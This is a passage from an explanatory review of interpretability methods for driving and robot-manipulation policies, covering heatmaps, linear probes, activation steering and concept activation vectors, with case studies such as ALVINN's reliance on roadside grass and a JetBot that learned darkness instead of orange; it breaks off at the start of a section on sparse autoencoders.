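The left side is the effect of moving only the cup, which is the weight $w$ in the cup-and-bowl example. A gradient heatmap shows only the size of the first factor on the right. The second factor, how each pixel changes as the cup moves, comes from the scene and would have different values if the cup changed colour instead. So an engineer can use the gradient to measure a concept's effect only after naming the concept and knowing how it alters the image. The heatmap also drops the signs, so pixels whose effects cancel out still look important.

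Relations between objects are even harder to identify from a heatmap, because a relation such as "the cup is left of the plate" has no pixels of its own, and a map that highlights both objects is consistent with many relations between them. Motzkus and Bernhard add that a heatmap highlights only the most prominent factor, which is a serious limitation in driving, where several factors usually matter at once. They make separate heatmaps for individual internal features, a method described in the section on driving planners.

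### ALVINN and the grass beside the road

This problem appeared more than thirty years ago in ALVINN, a small network at Carnegie Mellon University that steered a van from a 30-by-32-pixel image after training on a few minutes of human driving. Its features depended on the roads in the training data. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that the network formed detectors for painted lines when trained on multi-lane roads, and for road edges and road-shaped regions when trained on single-lane ones.

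Pomerleau (1992), in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, describes a version trained on about two miles of divided highway. Grass always lined the left side of that stretch and appeared as a dark triangle in the upper left corner of the image. The further left the van was, the larger the triangle, so its size was a good guide to how sharply to turn right. This network had only four hidden units (the neurons between image and output), and Pomerleau could draw the weights from the image to each of them as a picture. The largest weights came from the upper corners, while the network mostly ignored the centre and bottom of the image, including much of the road.

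The network's behaviour agreed with the picture. On 32 test images with a guardrail in place of the grass, its steering error more than doubled. On the road, it drove about four miles and then swerved at a bridge, where a concrete barrier replaced the grass. Pomerleau retrained it, randomly adding, recolouring or removing patches in three out of four image presentations, mostly near the upper corners. The weights from the corners shrank, its error on the guardrail images fell to about the level of the other images, and the best run reached 21.2 miles. Random pixel noise had made the steering worse, because it blurred the thin lane markings but left the large patch of grass visible.

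This is good evidence of a shortcut because the weight picture, the guardrail images and the retraining all support the same explanation. However, the picture came after the failure. Pomerleau recalls in Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* that he grabbed the wheel at a bridge and found the cause only after extensively testing the network's responses to different images.

An earlier version of ALVINN shows how weights alone can mislead. It also took input from a laser range finder. Pomerleau, in *ALVINN*, found that the hidden units' connections to that sensor looked sensible. Obstacles beside the expected road excited the units, and obstacles on it inhibited them. Yet replacing the sensor's readings with a constant, obstacle-free image made no noticeable difference to the driving.

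In his thesis, Pomerleau also went beyond pictures of weights by varying the road's position and heading in the input. He recorded each hidden unit's response and multiplied it by the unit's weight to the correct steering output. For a network trained without any left turns, the weight picture showed nothing obviously wrong, but this analysis showed that the network suppressed the correct output whenever the road required a left turn. The method worked because Pomerleau had named two concepts and could vary each smoothly, and he noted that such dimensions may be harder to find in other tasks.

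### Shifting the highlighted objects in PilotNet

NVIDIA's PilotNet did the same job as ALVINN with a much deeper network of five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, made heatmaps by averaging the channels in each convolutional layer. They enlarged the top layer's average to the size of the one below, multiplied the two together, and repeated this down to the input image. The heatmaps highlighted lane markings, the bases of other cars, and grass at the road's edge, but left out a nearly horizontal crosswalk line.

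The calculation uses neither the steering output nor the three fully connected layers that turn visual features into steering, so replacing those layers' weights with random numbers would leave every map unchanged. The maps alone therefore cannot show what determines the steering, which makes Bojarski and colleagues' separate test of them important.

They divided each image into the highlighted regions, widened by 30 pixels, and the background. Then they shifted sideways only the highlighted regions, only the background, or the whole image, and took the median change in steering over 200 images for each size of shift. Shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering in proportion to the shift, by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

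This resembles the cup-and-bowl test, and it shows that the steering follows the position of something in the highlighted regions. It does not show which object, because lane lines, parked cars and grass all moved together. The test also included no comparison with other regions of the same size. Bojarski and colleagues count bushes along the road's edge among the useful cues that engineers might not have anticipated, but grass beside the road was the cue that led ALVINN to swerve. Engineers cannot tell a helpful roadside cue from a dangerous one by looking at a heatmap, because the difference depends on whether the cue stays reliable on the roads where the car will drive.

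### Random networks and edited games

A map that explains a trained network should change when the network's training is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but guided backpropagation, a popular method that passes back only positive signals, gave nearly the same map after the upper layers were randomised. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised the examples, with over 95% accuracy in training but no better than chance on new images. Some methods still produced maps much like those of properly trained networks. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, also produces pictures that look like plausible explanations. Sixt, Granz and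 Landgraf (2020) found in *When Explanations Lie* that several versions of relevance propagation are also insensitive to the later layers.

Binder, Weber and colleagues replied in 2023 that the layer-by-layer check is unfair to some methods. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, so a region that strongly activates the lower layers will probably still contribute a lot to the now meaningless output, and a faithful map should stay partly the same. They also argue that the usual similarity scores favour noisy maps, which look different after any change. These objections weaken the check as a way of ranking methods, but they do not justify a map that cannot change at all when the upper layers do, such as PilotNet's. Passing the check also shows only that a method's maps depend on the weights, not that people draw correct conclusions from them.

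In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) tested conclusions drawn from heatmaps of agents that play Atari games. They used versions of the games in which they could change one element without changing the rest. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a tunnel through the wall earns many points. Heatmaps highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim for tunnels. But when the researchers mirrored the bricks, moving the tunnel to the other side, the highlight did not follow it. The agent seemed to be responding to the original arrangement of bricks rather than to tunnels in general.

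In a maze game called Amidar, the heatmaps highlighted the score display. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways, such as freezing it or making it count down. The agent's performance dropped by different amounts, while the heatmaps stayed similar. So the agent depended on the display, but the heatmaps gave little indication of how. Atrey and colleagues recommend using heatmaps to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments. Defenders of heatmaps can accept this, since many of them claim only that heatmaps suggest hypotheses.

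### What the impossibility theorems exclude

Some heatmap methods have mathematical guarantees. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along a path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the real image. SHAP averages the effect of adding each input to different sets of the others. Both are *complete*, meaning their attributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output.

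A complete method can give the same attribution for two policies that respond differently when an object moves. Suppose a policy's only input is the cup's position $c$ in centimetres, with baseline $c=0$. Policy A moves the hand to $c$. Policy B moves it to 0 if $c<10$ and to 20 otherwise. Both policies send the hand to 0 at the baseline and to 20 when $c=20$, so any complete method must attribute $20-0=20$ to the cup's position in both cases. If someone moves the cup to 25, policy A moves the hand to 25, while policy B leaves it at 20.

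Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their result applies when the method is complete and *linear*, where linear roughly means that if a model is a sum of simpler models, its attributions are the sum of theirs. The class of possible models must also be moderately rich, as neural networks are. Under these conditions, no rule for inferring from the attributions alone how the output responds to a feature near the given input can be guaranteed to do better than guessing. In the worst case, any such rule's rates of correct detections and correct all-clears add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

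The theorems do not cover plain gradients, Grad-CAM or attention maps, because these methods are not complete. The theorems also concern the worst case over a class of models, and trained networks may be better behaved than policy B. Someone would have to show this for the policy in question, though, and a policy that has memorised a few grasp positions would look a lot like B. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. In the example, two runs with the cup at 20 and 25 are enough to answer the question.

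### Finding a cue that nobody suspected

If an engineer already suspects that the bowl influences the policy, moving the bowl is a better test than any heatmap. Heatmaps are most useful when nobody has a particular influence in mind, because they cover the whole image and don't require a list of concepts.

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether heatmaps and other explanations would reveal a classifier's reliance on an artificial cue to someone who did not know what the cue was. They planted cues such as a small tag, a stripe or a blurred background in medical and dog-breed images, and trained classifiers that verifiably relied on them. Heatmaps were ineffective, as were explanations based on concepts and those based on influential training examples. Blur was especially hard to find because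 it has no outline for a heatmap to highlight. The heatmaps also appeared to show reliance on a cue in models that did not use it. For a robot, lighting and camera angle resemble the blur more than the tag because they affect every pixel.

The best counterexample is probably *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, by Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019). They applied relevance propagation to an image classifier that recognised horses and found that, on many horse pictures, the relevance fell on a photographer's tag in the corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the data had this tag, which nobody had planted as a cue. When they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the picture a horse. They also developed a way to group a dataset's heatmaps by similarity, so that a person can inspect a few typical patterns instead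 of thousands of images.

These results are compatible. The tag was small, visible and always in about the same place, and Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed its effect by editing images. Heatmaps might well also reveal a bowl that always stands beside the cup. A clean set of heatmaps is much weaker evidence, since the Adebayo study suggests that heatmaps could easily miss a cue like the lighting.

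### Recent maps of vision-language-action models

Researchers now use heatmaps to compare ways of building and training policies. *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) compares methods of condensing image features before a policy uses them. Methods that preserve where each feature appeared in the image produced heatmaps concentrated on the object and the gripper, while plain averaging produced more diffuse ones.

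Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?*, compared seven VLAs trained on the same number of samples. One learned only to predict actions. Three used about half their samples to learn to predict a compressed code for how the scene changes, and the other three used about half to learn to predict features of a future image. For each policy, Shen and colleagues averaged the attention from the action tokens to the image over the last four layers, all heads and three random seeds. On a kitchen scene, the action-only policy's map was diffuse. The map for a policy trained to predict future-image features computed by the video model V-JEPA 2 highlighted the stove and the robot. The map for LAPA-DINOv3, a policy trained on change codes, highlighted areas around the gripper and nearby containers.

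Shen and colleagues suggest that more focused attention may have contributed to the better results of some policies. Their own scores give this mixed support:

| Training target | Attention map | LIBERO success | Real-robot points (of 640) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | Diffuse | 96.5% | 412 |
| Actions and change codes (LAPA-DINOv3) | Gripper and containers | 95.9% | 358 |
| Actions and future features (V-JEPA 2) | Stove and robot | 98.0% | 502 |

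The policy that attended to the gripper and containers did slightly worse than the one with diffuse attention on LIBERO and clearly worse on the real robot, though it did better on CALVIN, another simulated benchmark. The maps cover only two scenes, and each has its own colour scale, so equally bright spots in two maps can represent different amounts of attention.

In *STAR*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) alter the image instead of reading attention. They paint over the target object with the image's average colour and measure how much each layer's activation changes, relative to its original size. In π0.5, the change grows through the early and middle layers and shrinks in the late ones. They interpret this as visual information about the object fading before the policy produces its movement. But activations often grow with depth, so the score could also shrink because it is divided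 by a larger number, even if the information is still there.

Their remedy carries the direction of earlier layers' updates into the late layers without retraining the network or editing its attention weights. It raised the success rate by an average of 4 percentage points across their main experiments, which suggests that how the network processes visual information after attention has gathered it can affect the robot's success. But painting over an object removes its colour, shape and position together, so the measurement cannot separate these concepts any better than a heatmap can.

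## Tests with labelled examples: linear probes and concept activation vectors

A heatmap that highlights an orange box doesn't show whether the box's colour, brightness or position matters. Engineers can test one concept at a time by supplying labelled examples, such as pictures of dark and light objects. A linear probe trained on these examples can show whether a layer encodes the concept. Gradients can then give some evidence about whether the concept affects the output.

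### Probing OpenVLA for objects and actions

A linear probe takes a layer's activation $h$ and computes

$$\hat{y}=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The network stays frozen. Training adjusts only the probe's weights $w$ and offset $b$, so that $\hat{y}$ comes out near 1 when the concept is present and near 0 when it is absent. For a continuous quantity, such as a cup's position, the probe leaves out $\sigma$, and researchers usually report $R^2$, the share of the quantity's variation that the probe predicts. An $R^2$ of 1 is perfect, and always guessing the average gives 0.

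Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, trained 66 linear probes on OpenVLA, using five successful rollouts of each of the ten tasks in LIBERO's Spatial suite. Detector programs labelled each frame with 224 statements about objects, such as "bowl 1 is on the plate", and 12 about actions, such as "the arm should move towards the plate". For each of the language model's 33 sets of activations (its input and the outputs of its 32 layers), they trained one probe to predict the object statements and another to predict the action statements. Each rollout went entirely into the training set or the test set, because neighbouring frames look almost the same and a probe could score well by memorising them if they were split between the two.

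The probes were more than 90% accurate at most layers. Lu and colleagues had expected them to be more accurate for objects at early layers and for actions at late layers, but they found no such pattern. They suspect the test was too easy. Apart from the two bowls, every object starts in the same place in all ten tasks, and the robot always puts a bowl on the plate.

The scoring also makes high accuracy easier to reach. Lu and colleagues dropped statements that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of frames, but did not balance the rest. If a statement is true in 5% of frames, a probe that always outputs "false" scores 95%. Each instruction also describes where the target bowl stands, for example between the plate and the ramekin, so a probe could get some spatial statements right from the encoded words even if the network had extracted no information from the image.

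Lu and colleagues fed the probes' outputs to DIARC, a symbolic reasoning system that could use them to detect contradictions, such as a bowl that is both on the plate and in a drawer. A monitor like this can work as long as the policy encodes the state of the scene, even if the policy never acts on that information.

### Why an accurate probe does not show use

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and both always equal the cup's position $c$. A linear probe then recovers $c$ exactly with any weights that add up to 1. One policy built on this layer moves the hand to $2h_2-h_1$, which equals $c$, so the hand always goes to the cup. Another moves the hand to a memorised spot. The probe is equally accurate for both policies because its training uses nothing after the layer. For the same reason, a probe could identify the kind of instruction given to OpenVLA-OFT almost perfectly,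 even though the robot hardly needed the instruction in some scenes.

The example also shows that changing activations along a probe's direction can have the wrong effect on behaviour, because the rest of the network may respond to that direction differently from the probe. If training happens to find the weights $(1,0)$, adding 1 to $h_1$ shifts the probe's estimate of the cup's position 1 cm to the right, but in the policy that goes to the cup, it moves the hand 1 cm to the left.

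### Probes that learn the answer themselves

More flexible probes have another problem. If the activations preserve most of the information in the image, a large enough probe could learn to detect cups by itself, as it could from the raw pixels. Its accuracy would then depend more on what the probe had learned than on what the network had computed.

Hewitt and Liang devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they built a *control task* by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only memorise them. The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control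 task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 percentage points to the real score and more than 21 to the probe's ability to memorise, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because probes could identify individual words more easily from the first layer.

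*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probes need controls but objects to this one. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label. The best model for the control task therefore only memorises, which makes the control a different kind of problem from the real task. Selectivity is probably best treated as a rough warning, but it remains in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as the way to check whether a high probe score reflects the representation.

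A robot probe is more likely to exploit the time within a rollout than word identity. If the robot usually grasps the bowl at about frame 40, a probe for "grasped" can do well by detecting how far the arm has got. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models, where a step's position in a chain of reasoning helps predict its label. Its control shuffles the real labels among steps at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on shuffled ones, so they were using more than position.

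The same control would also work for a robot. Researchers would take frame 40 from many rollouts and shuffle the "grasped" labels among those frames, then do the same for every other frame number. A probe that detects only elapsed time would score about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. Lu and colleagues report no control of this kind.

### Predicting how the scene will change

Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, used a different safeguard. They compared probes on the activations of OpenVLA's language model with probes on the output of its vision encoder alone. Using 400 LIBERO episodes, they trained the probes to predict how the average of the encoder's vectors for an image would change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 frames. The language model probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.09 to 0.18 for one frame ahead, depending on the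 suite, and 0.52 to 0.67 for 30 frames ahead. The encoder probes did worse in every comparison, so the later layers had added something useful. The probes also failed when Molinari and colleagues shuffled the labels.

Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA contains an internal world model, which is a strong reading of their evidence. Their data include only one future for each scene, the one that was recorded, so a probe can predict it even if the activations encode only where the arm usually goes next. A world model in the ordinary sense would also support predictions about movements the robot does not make. The averaging also makes it impossible to tell which object the probe predicts will move.

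In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested alternative movements in a simulator. Their robot, controlled by OpenVLA-OFT, had to put two mugs on two plates. At each of 404 moments, they ran 32 different sequences of eight actions. They trained a probe to predict how far each mug would move, given the policy's activation and the chosen sequence. On new episodes, its $R^2$ was between 0.90 and 0.98, compared with 0.80 to 0.95 for a version that assumed a sequence has the same effect in every situation. So the activations encode some of what determines an action's effect, which could include whether the gripper is holding a mug.

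### Linear observers and controllers

In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) used linear probes, which they call observers, to compare four VLAs: OpenVLA, π0.5 and two earlier relatives of π0.5. The best layer gave an $R^2$ of between 0.81 and 1.00 for the gripper's position and between 0.53 and 0.99 for its orientation. The probes were less accurate for the movements that the robot was about to make, especially in real-world recordings. Some of the high scores for position and orientation are unsurprising, because models that receive the robot's joint positions as an input only have to preserve them. OpenVLA receives a single image and no joint positions, so its scores are better evidence of what a model extracts from vision.

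In an abstract for the ICML conference, Buurmeijer and colleagues link the poor readability of actions in OpenVLA to its architecture, but in their longer text they report a bigger gap between simulated and real data than between architectures. Since they tested OpenVLA only on real recordings, its low scores may come from the data rather than its architecture.

They also used the observers to change what π0.5 does. Suppose an observer reads a quantity as $\hat{\xi}=W\cdot x+b$, where $x$ is a layer's activation averaged over all tokens, and an engineer wants the quantity to be at least $\xi_{\min}$. Adding a vector $u$ to the activation changes the reading by $W\cdot u$. The shortest vector that makes up the shortfall points along $W$:

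$$u=(\xi_{\min}-\hat{\xi})\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2}.$$

If the reading is already high enough, the controller adds nothing. An upper limit works the same way. The table shows how often the robot did what the engineers wanted.

| Desired behaviour | Unmodified π0.5 | Reworded instruction | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base (simulated) | 28% | 40% | 73% |
| Grasp a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 74% |
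| Choose a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 100% |

The wine-bottle figures come from 100 rollouts per method and the others from 50. They are good evidence that the later computation responds to these directions, but they do not show that the policy has a concept of "safe for an oven", or even of glass. Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted the observers to 50 earlier rollouts of the unmodified policy, so the direction may only separate rollouts by which of the two bowls the robot was heading for.

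Jeong and colleagues found that pushing along a probe's direction can easily have the opposite of the intended effect. Their ordinary probes read the mugs' current positions fairly well, with an $R^2$ of between 0.58 and 0.97. But when they pushed the activation along such a probe's direction to raise the gripper, the gripper typically ended up 4.2 mm lower. For four of the seven quantities they tested, the median change went the wrong way, much as in the example with $h_1$ and $h_2$. They then computed a direction that took account of how the policy's final layers turn activations into movements. A push of the same size along this direction raised the gripper by 9.8 mm.

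The two studies are compatible. Several of Buurmeijer and colleagues' observers decoded what the robot was going to do, and a direction that encodes an upcoming action is more likely to lead to that action than one that encodes where a mug currently is.

### Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

Most concept research builds on a method that also takes the rest of the network into account. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for image classifiers. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", an engineer collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at some layer. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in activation space. The *concept activation vector* (CAV), $v$, is the unit vector perpendicular to that surface, pointing towards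 the striped examples.

The next step is to ask how the output would change if the activation moved slightly in that direction. If $g(h)$ is the network's score for "zebra" as a function of the activation $h$, the answer for an image $x$ is the directional derivative

$$S(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{g(h(x)+\epsilon v)-g(h(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla g(h(x))\cdot v.$$

A positive value means that a small step towards "striped" makes "zebra" more likely. The *TCAV score* (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of zebra images for which the value is positive:

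$$\text{TCAV}=\frac{\text{number of images with } S(x)>0}{\text{number of images}}.$$

A score of 0.9 therefore means that the step would raise the zebra score in 90% of the images. It doesn't measure the size of the increase, so a concept that would raise the zebra score slightly in every image gets 1, while one that would raise it a lot in only half of them gets 0.5.

Any two groups of pictures will produce some vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They accept a concept only if the average score differs significantly from 0.5. They also suggest separating related concepts directly, for example by training the classifier on striped against dotted pictures. They tested the method on a dataset built so that they roughly knew the right answer, and the scores followed it closely.

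TCAV is closer than a probe to measuring use because it includes the gradient of the output, but its score still depends on which direction the classifier finds. In the example with $h_1$ and $h_2$, the hand goes to $2h_2-h_1$, so the gradient is $(-1,2)$. In every frame, the derivative is $-1$ along $v=(1,0)$, which gives a score of 0, and 2 along $v=(0,1)$, which gives a score of 1. The scores differ even though both directions track the cup perfectly and the policy is the same. This can easily happen in real layers, which have thousands of coordinates, many carrying overlapping information.

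### BaTCAVe and continuous commands

A robot does not output a class such as "zebra", so Sagar, Taparia and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Conceptual Explanations for Neural Networks in Robot Decision-Making*, adapted TCAV to continuous commands. Their method is called BaTCAVe. It uses *input concepts*, which sets of examples define as before, and *action concepts*, which are conditions on the robot's commands. For instance, "the arm moves right and down with the gripper open" becomes

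$$\left(\frac{dx}{dt}>0\right)\wedge\left(\frac{dz}{dt}<0\right)\wedge(d>0.5),$$

where $d$ is the width of the gripper's opening and $\wedge$ means "and". An engineer can then ask which input concepts push the policy towards that kind of movement.

BaTCAVe also replaces the single vector $v$ with a probability distribution over vectors. A few dozen examples in a space with thousands of dimensions usually leave many ways to separate the two groups. By Bayes' theorem,

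$$p(v\mid\text{labels, examples})\propto p(\text{labels}\mid v,\text{examples})\;p(v).$$

The prior $p(v)$ is a normal distribution, and the other factor is high for vectors that classify the examples correctly. No exact formula exists for the result, so the method fits an approximate distribution $q(v)$ and draws $R$ vectors from it. The mean score over $N$ test inputs is

$$\bar{s}=\frac{1}{RN}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\mathbf{1}\big[\nabla g(h(x_n))\cdot v_r>0\big],$$

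where the bracket counts 1 if the derivative is positive and 0 if it is not, and $g$ is now the command of interest. The standard deviation gives the spread. Sagar and colleagues combine the spread with the accuracy of the concept classifier to decide how far to trust an explanation:

| Classifier accuracy | Spread of the score | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Any | Off-base: the examples do not define a usable concept |
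| High | High | Imprecise: several different explanations fit |
| High | Low | Precise: the explanation is consistent |

Users set the thresholds themselves, and might be stricter when approving a self-driving car than when debugging a factory arm. A high spread may occur because the examples are too few or too similar, or because the two groups overlap, and the method cannot distinguish between these causes.

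### The JetBot that learned "dark"

Sagar and colleagues' best example is a JetBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They wanted it to avoid orange obstacles. They replaced AlexNet's last layer with two outputs, "obstacle" and "free", and fine-tuned the network on 175 images of each kind, using an orange box as the obstacle. The network reached 100% accuracy on validation images.

They then described the network to 20 engineering students who had at least a year's experience of training neural networks, and showed them the training images without mentioning the goal. Many of the students expected the network to have learned to distinguish orange from other colours. BaTCAVe's results suggested that the network was responding to darkness instead, and that the orange box counted as one dark object among others. Common heatmap methods highlighted the box, which was consistent with both explanations.

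To check the result, Sagar and colleagues gradually changed the brightness of the orange object, and the network's confidence changed. This is the most convincing part of the experiment because the object stayed orange while its brightness varied, which shows that the network used brightness. Showing that the network ignored colour would also require testing a box of another colour with the same brightness.

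The concept scores alone would have been weaker evidence. The contrasting examples for "dark" were light pictures, while those for "orange" were pictures in which each pixel had a random colour. The two scores therefore measure slightly different things, and a higher score for "dark" does not by itself establish that darkness mattered more.

Changes in training also changed the scores. When Sagar and colleagues fine-tuned only the final layer, "orange" became more prominent than "dark", as they had originally wanted. In networks trained on a wider range of obstacles, "dark" no longer stood out. This makes sense, since darkness is a poor guide to obstacles that vary in brightness.

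### Robot arms and simulated driving

The results for robot arms are harder to interpret. Sagar and colleagues trained policies for three simulated tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a nut onto a peg. These policies received measurements rather than images. The table shows the scores and their spreads for the cube task.

| Input concept | Upward movement | Movement along the x-axis |
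|---|---|---|
| Object measurements | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 0.84 ± 0.31 |
| Gripper position | 0.99 ± 0.04 | 0.42 ± 0.40 |
| Gripper orientation | 0.42 ± 0.49 | 0.42 ± 0.49 |
| Gripper opening | 0.39 ± 0.48 | 0.42 ± 0.49 |

In a score of 0.42 with a spread of 0.49, the spread adds almost no information. If a yes-or-no quantity is positive with probability $p$, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.49 for $p=0.42$. No quantity between 0 and 1 with that mean can have a larger spread. The entry therefore shows only that a step towards the concept raised the command 42% of the time. A meaningless direction would give a similar result, so the score is weak evidence about whether the gripper's orientation matters. One entry in the full results, 0.28 ± 0.73, is presumably a misprint, because the spread for a mean of 0.28 cannot exceed 0.45.

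A concept can be strongly related to a command even when its score is low. In the can task, the object measurements scored 0.0 ± 0.0 for movement along the y-axis, which means that a step towards the concept never raised the command. If the step consistently lowered the command, the relation is just as strong as with a score of 1. Sagar and colleagues, however, treat a higher score as a better explanation.

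A bigger problem is that the "object" vector separates realistic object measurements from random ones. Its positive examples combined real measurements of the object with random numbers for all the other inputs, and its negative examples were entirely random. An engineer who wants to know whether the arm follows the cube would need a vector for "the cube is further to the right", and none of these scores uses one.

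When the robot used a camera and written instructions instead of measurements, the scores for image concepts were highly uncertain. Among the language concepts, verbs such as "lift" mattered most while the robot was lifting the cube.

Sagar and colleagues studied a policy that steered a simulated car from camera images. At one point the car drifted until it pointed off the road. As it steered back, the score for "black shades", which correspond to the road, went up. The researchers interpret this as the car recovering by focusing on the road. The timing fits, but the score may also have risen because more of the road came into view as the car turned. Traffic cones scored lower than random images, probably because a distant cone fills so few pixels that the network barely responds to it.

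They also found a score of 0 at the last convolutional layer and 0.822 at the last fully connected layer. From this they inferred that the image encoder was not the source of the errors and that the policy needed more training. The comparison assumes that the vector means the same thing in both layers.

### Examples, entanglement, layers and positions

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, show why that assumption is unsafe. They call two CAVs consistent if adding one at an early layer has exactly the same effect, for every input, as adding the other at a later layer. The layers between them are non-linear, so the effect of adding a fixed vector depends on the activations it is added to, and in general no two CAVs are consistent. A concept may therefore score high in one layer and low in another, and both results can be correct. Nicolson and colleagues recommend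 computing CAVs for several layers.

A CAV can also represent more than its label. It is *entangled* with a second concept if examples of that concept also lie further along it than other images do. In the JetBot images, for example, a nearby box fills more of the picture than a distant one and could make the whole image darker. A vector for "dark" might then also respond to "near", and the score would mix the effects of both. Engineers can check for entanglement by measuring the angles between the vectors for related concepts. Nicolson and colleagues re-examined a published use of CAVs in skin-cancer diagnosis and found that entanglement had made the explanations impossible to interpret. The choice of negative examples also substantially affected what a vector meant.

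Position matters especially for robots. If the cup stands on the left in every example, the CAV for "cup" may really represent "cup on the left". A step along it would then make the arm more likely to move left, and an engineer could wrongly conclude that cups in general push the arm to the left. Nicolson and colleagues show that this dependence on position can also be useful. They train one vector on striped objects on the left of the image and another on striped objects on the right, then check whether the network responds differently to the two. A difference may be a flaw in an image classifier, but the lack of one would be more worrying in a robot that has to reach for a cup.

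Most of this research has been done on image classifiers. The review *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) found that it had concentrated on static properties of images in convolutional networks and had largely neglected movement, other sensors and transformers, all of which VLAs involve. Many methods also locate a concept by assuming that each activation belongs to a known part of the image, which holds in a convolutional network but not in the later layers of a transformer.

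### Can the explanation reproduce the output?

A stricter test of an explanation is whether someone could use it to predict what the network will do. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), Kumar and Ahuja apply this test to methods that find their own concepts and assign each an importance. Their measure, SURF, multiplies the strength of each concept in an image by its importance, adds the results into a score for each class, and compares these scores with the network's own.

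They first checked the measure on explanations of known quality. A perfect explanation should score best, one with random importances worse, and one with random concepts worse still. SURF scored them in this order. One earlier measure gave a perfect score to explanations with random importances because it never used the importances. Another trained an extra network with about a million parameters to reconstruct the output. In one version, the extra network's agreement with the original network's top class rose from 9% for the perfect explanation to 98% for the fully random one. The extra network had apparently learned the answer itself, as an overly flexible probe can.

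Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods and found that none was faithful. On an object classifier, the best method assigned about 20% of the probability to different classes than the network did. On a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, its age estimates differed from the network's by 3.7 years on average.

The test covered only the final layer and did not include TCAV or BaTCAVe. It would be hard to apply to these two, because nobody can calculate the command from their scores. A score of 0.98 for "object", for example, indicates the direction in which a small change would push the command. The support for BaTCAVe's explanation of the JetBot came from the brightness experiment, which compared a prediction with what the network did.

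All of these methods except those Kumar and Ahuja tested also require someone to name the concept beforehand. Sagar and colleagues tested the JetBot for orange, darkness and distance. If they had left out darkness, they could have found that "orange" scored poorly without learning what the network had used instead. They acknowledge that the quality of an explanation depends on which concepts people test, and they plan to develop ways to find candidate concepts automatically.

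## Features extracted from a manipulation policy's own activity

With a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), researchers don't have to name concepts beforehand. The SAE splits a policy's activations into contributions from a large set of learned directions, called *features*, and researchers then try to work out what each feature represents. In principle, this could reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, such as the JetBot's use of darkness. So far, most of the features that researchers have identified and tested in robot policies describe how the arm moves, and there is less evidence about visual concepts.

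### Why one coordinate responds to many concepts

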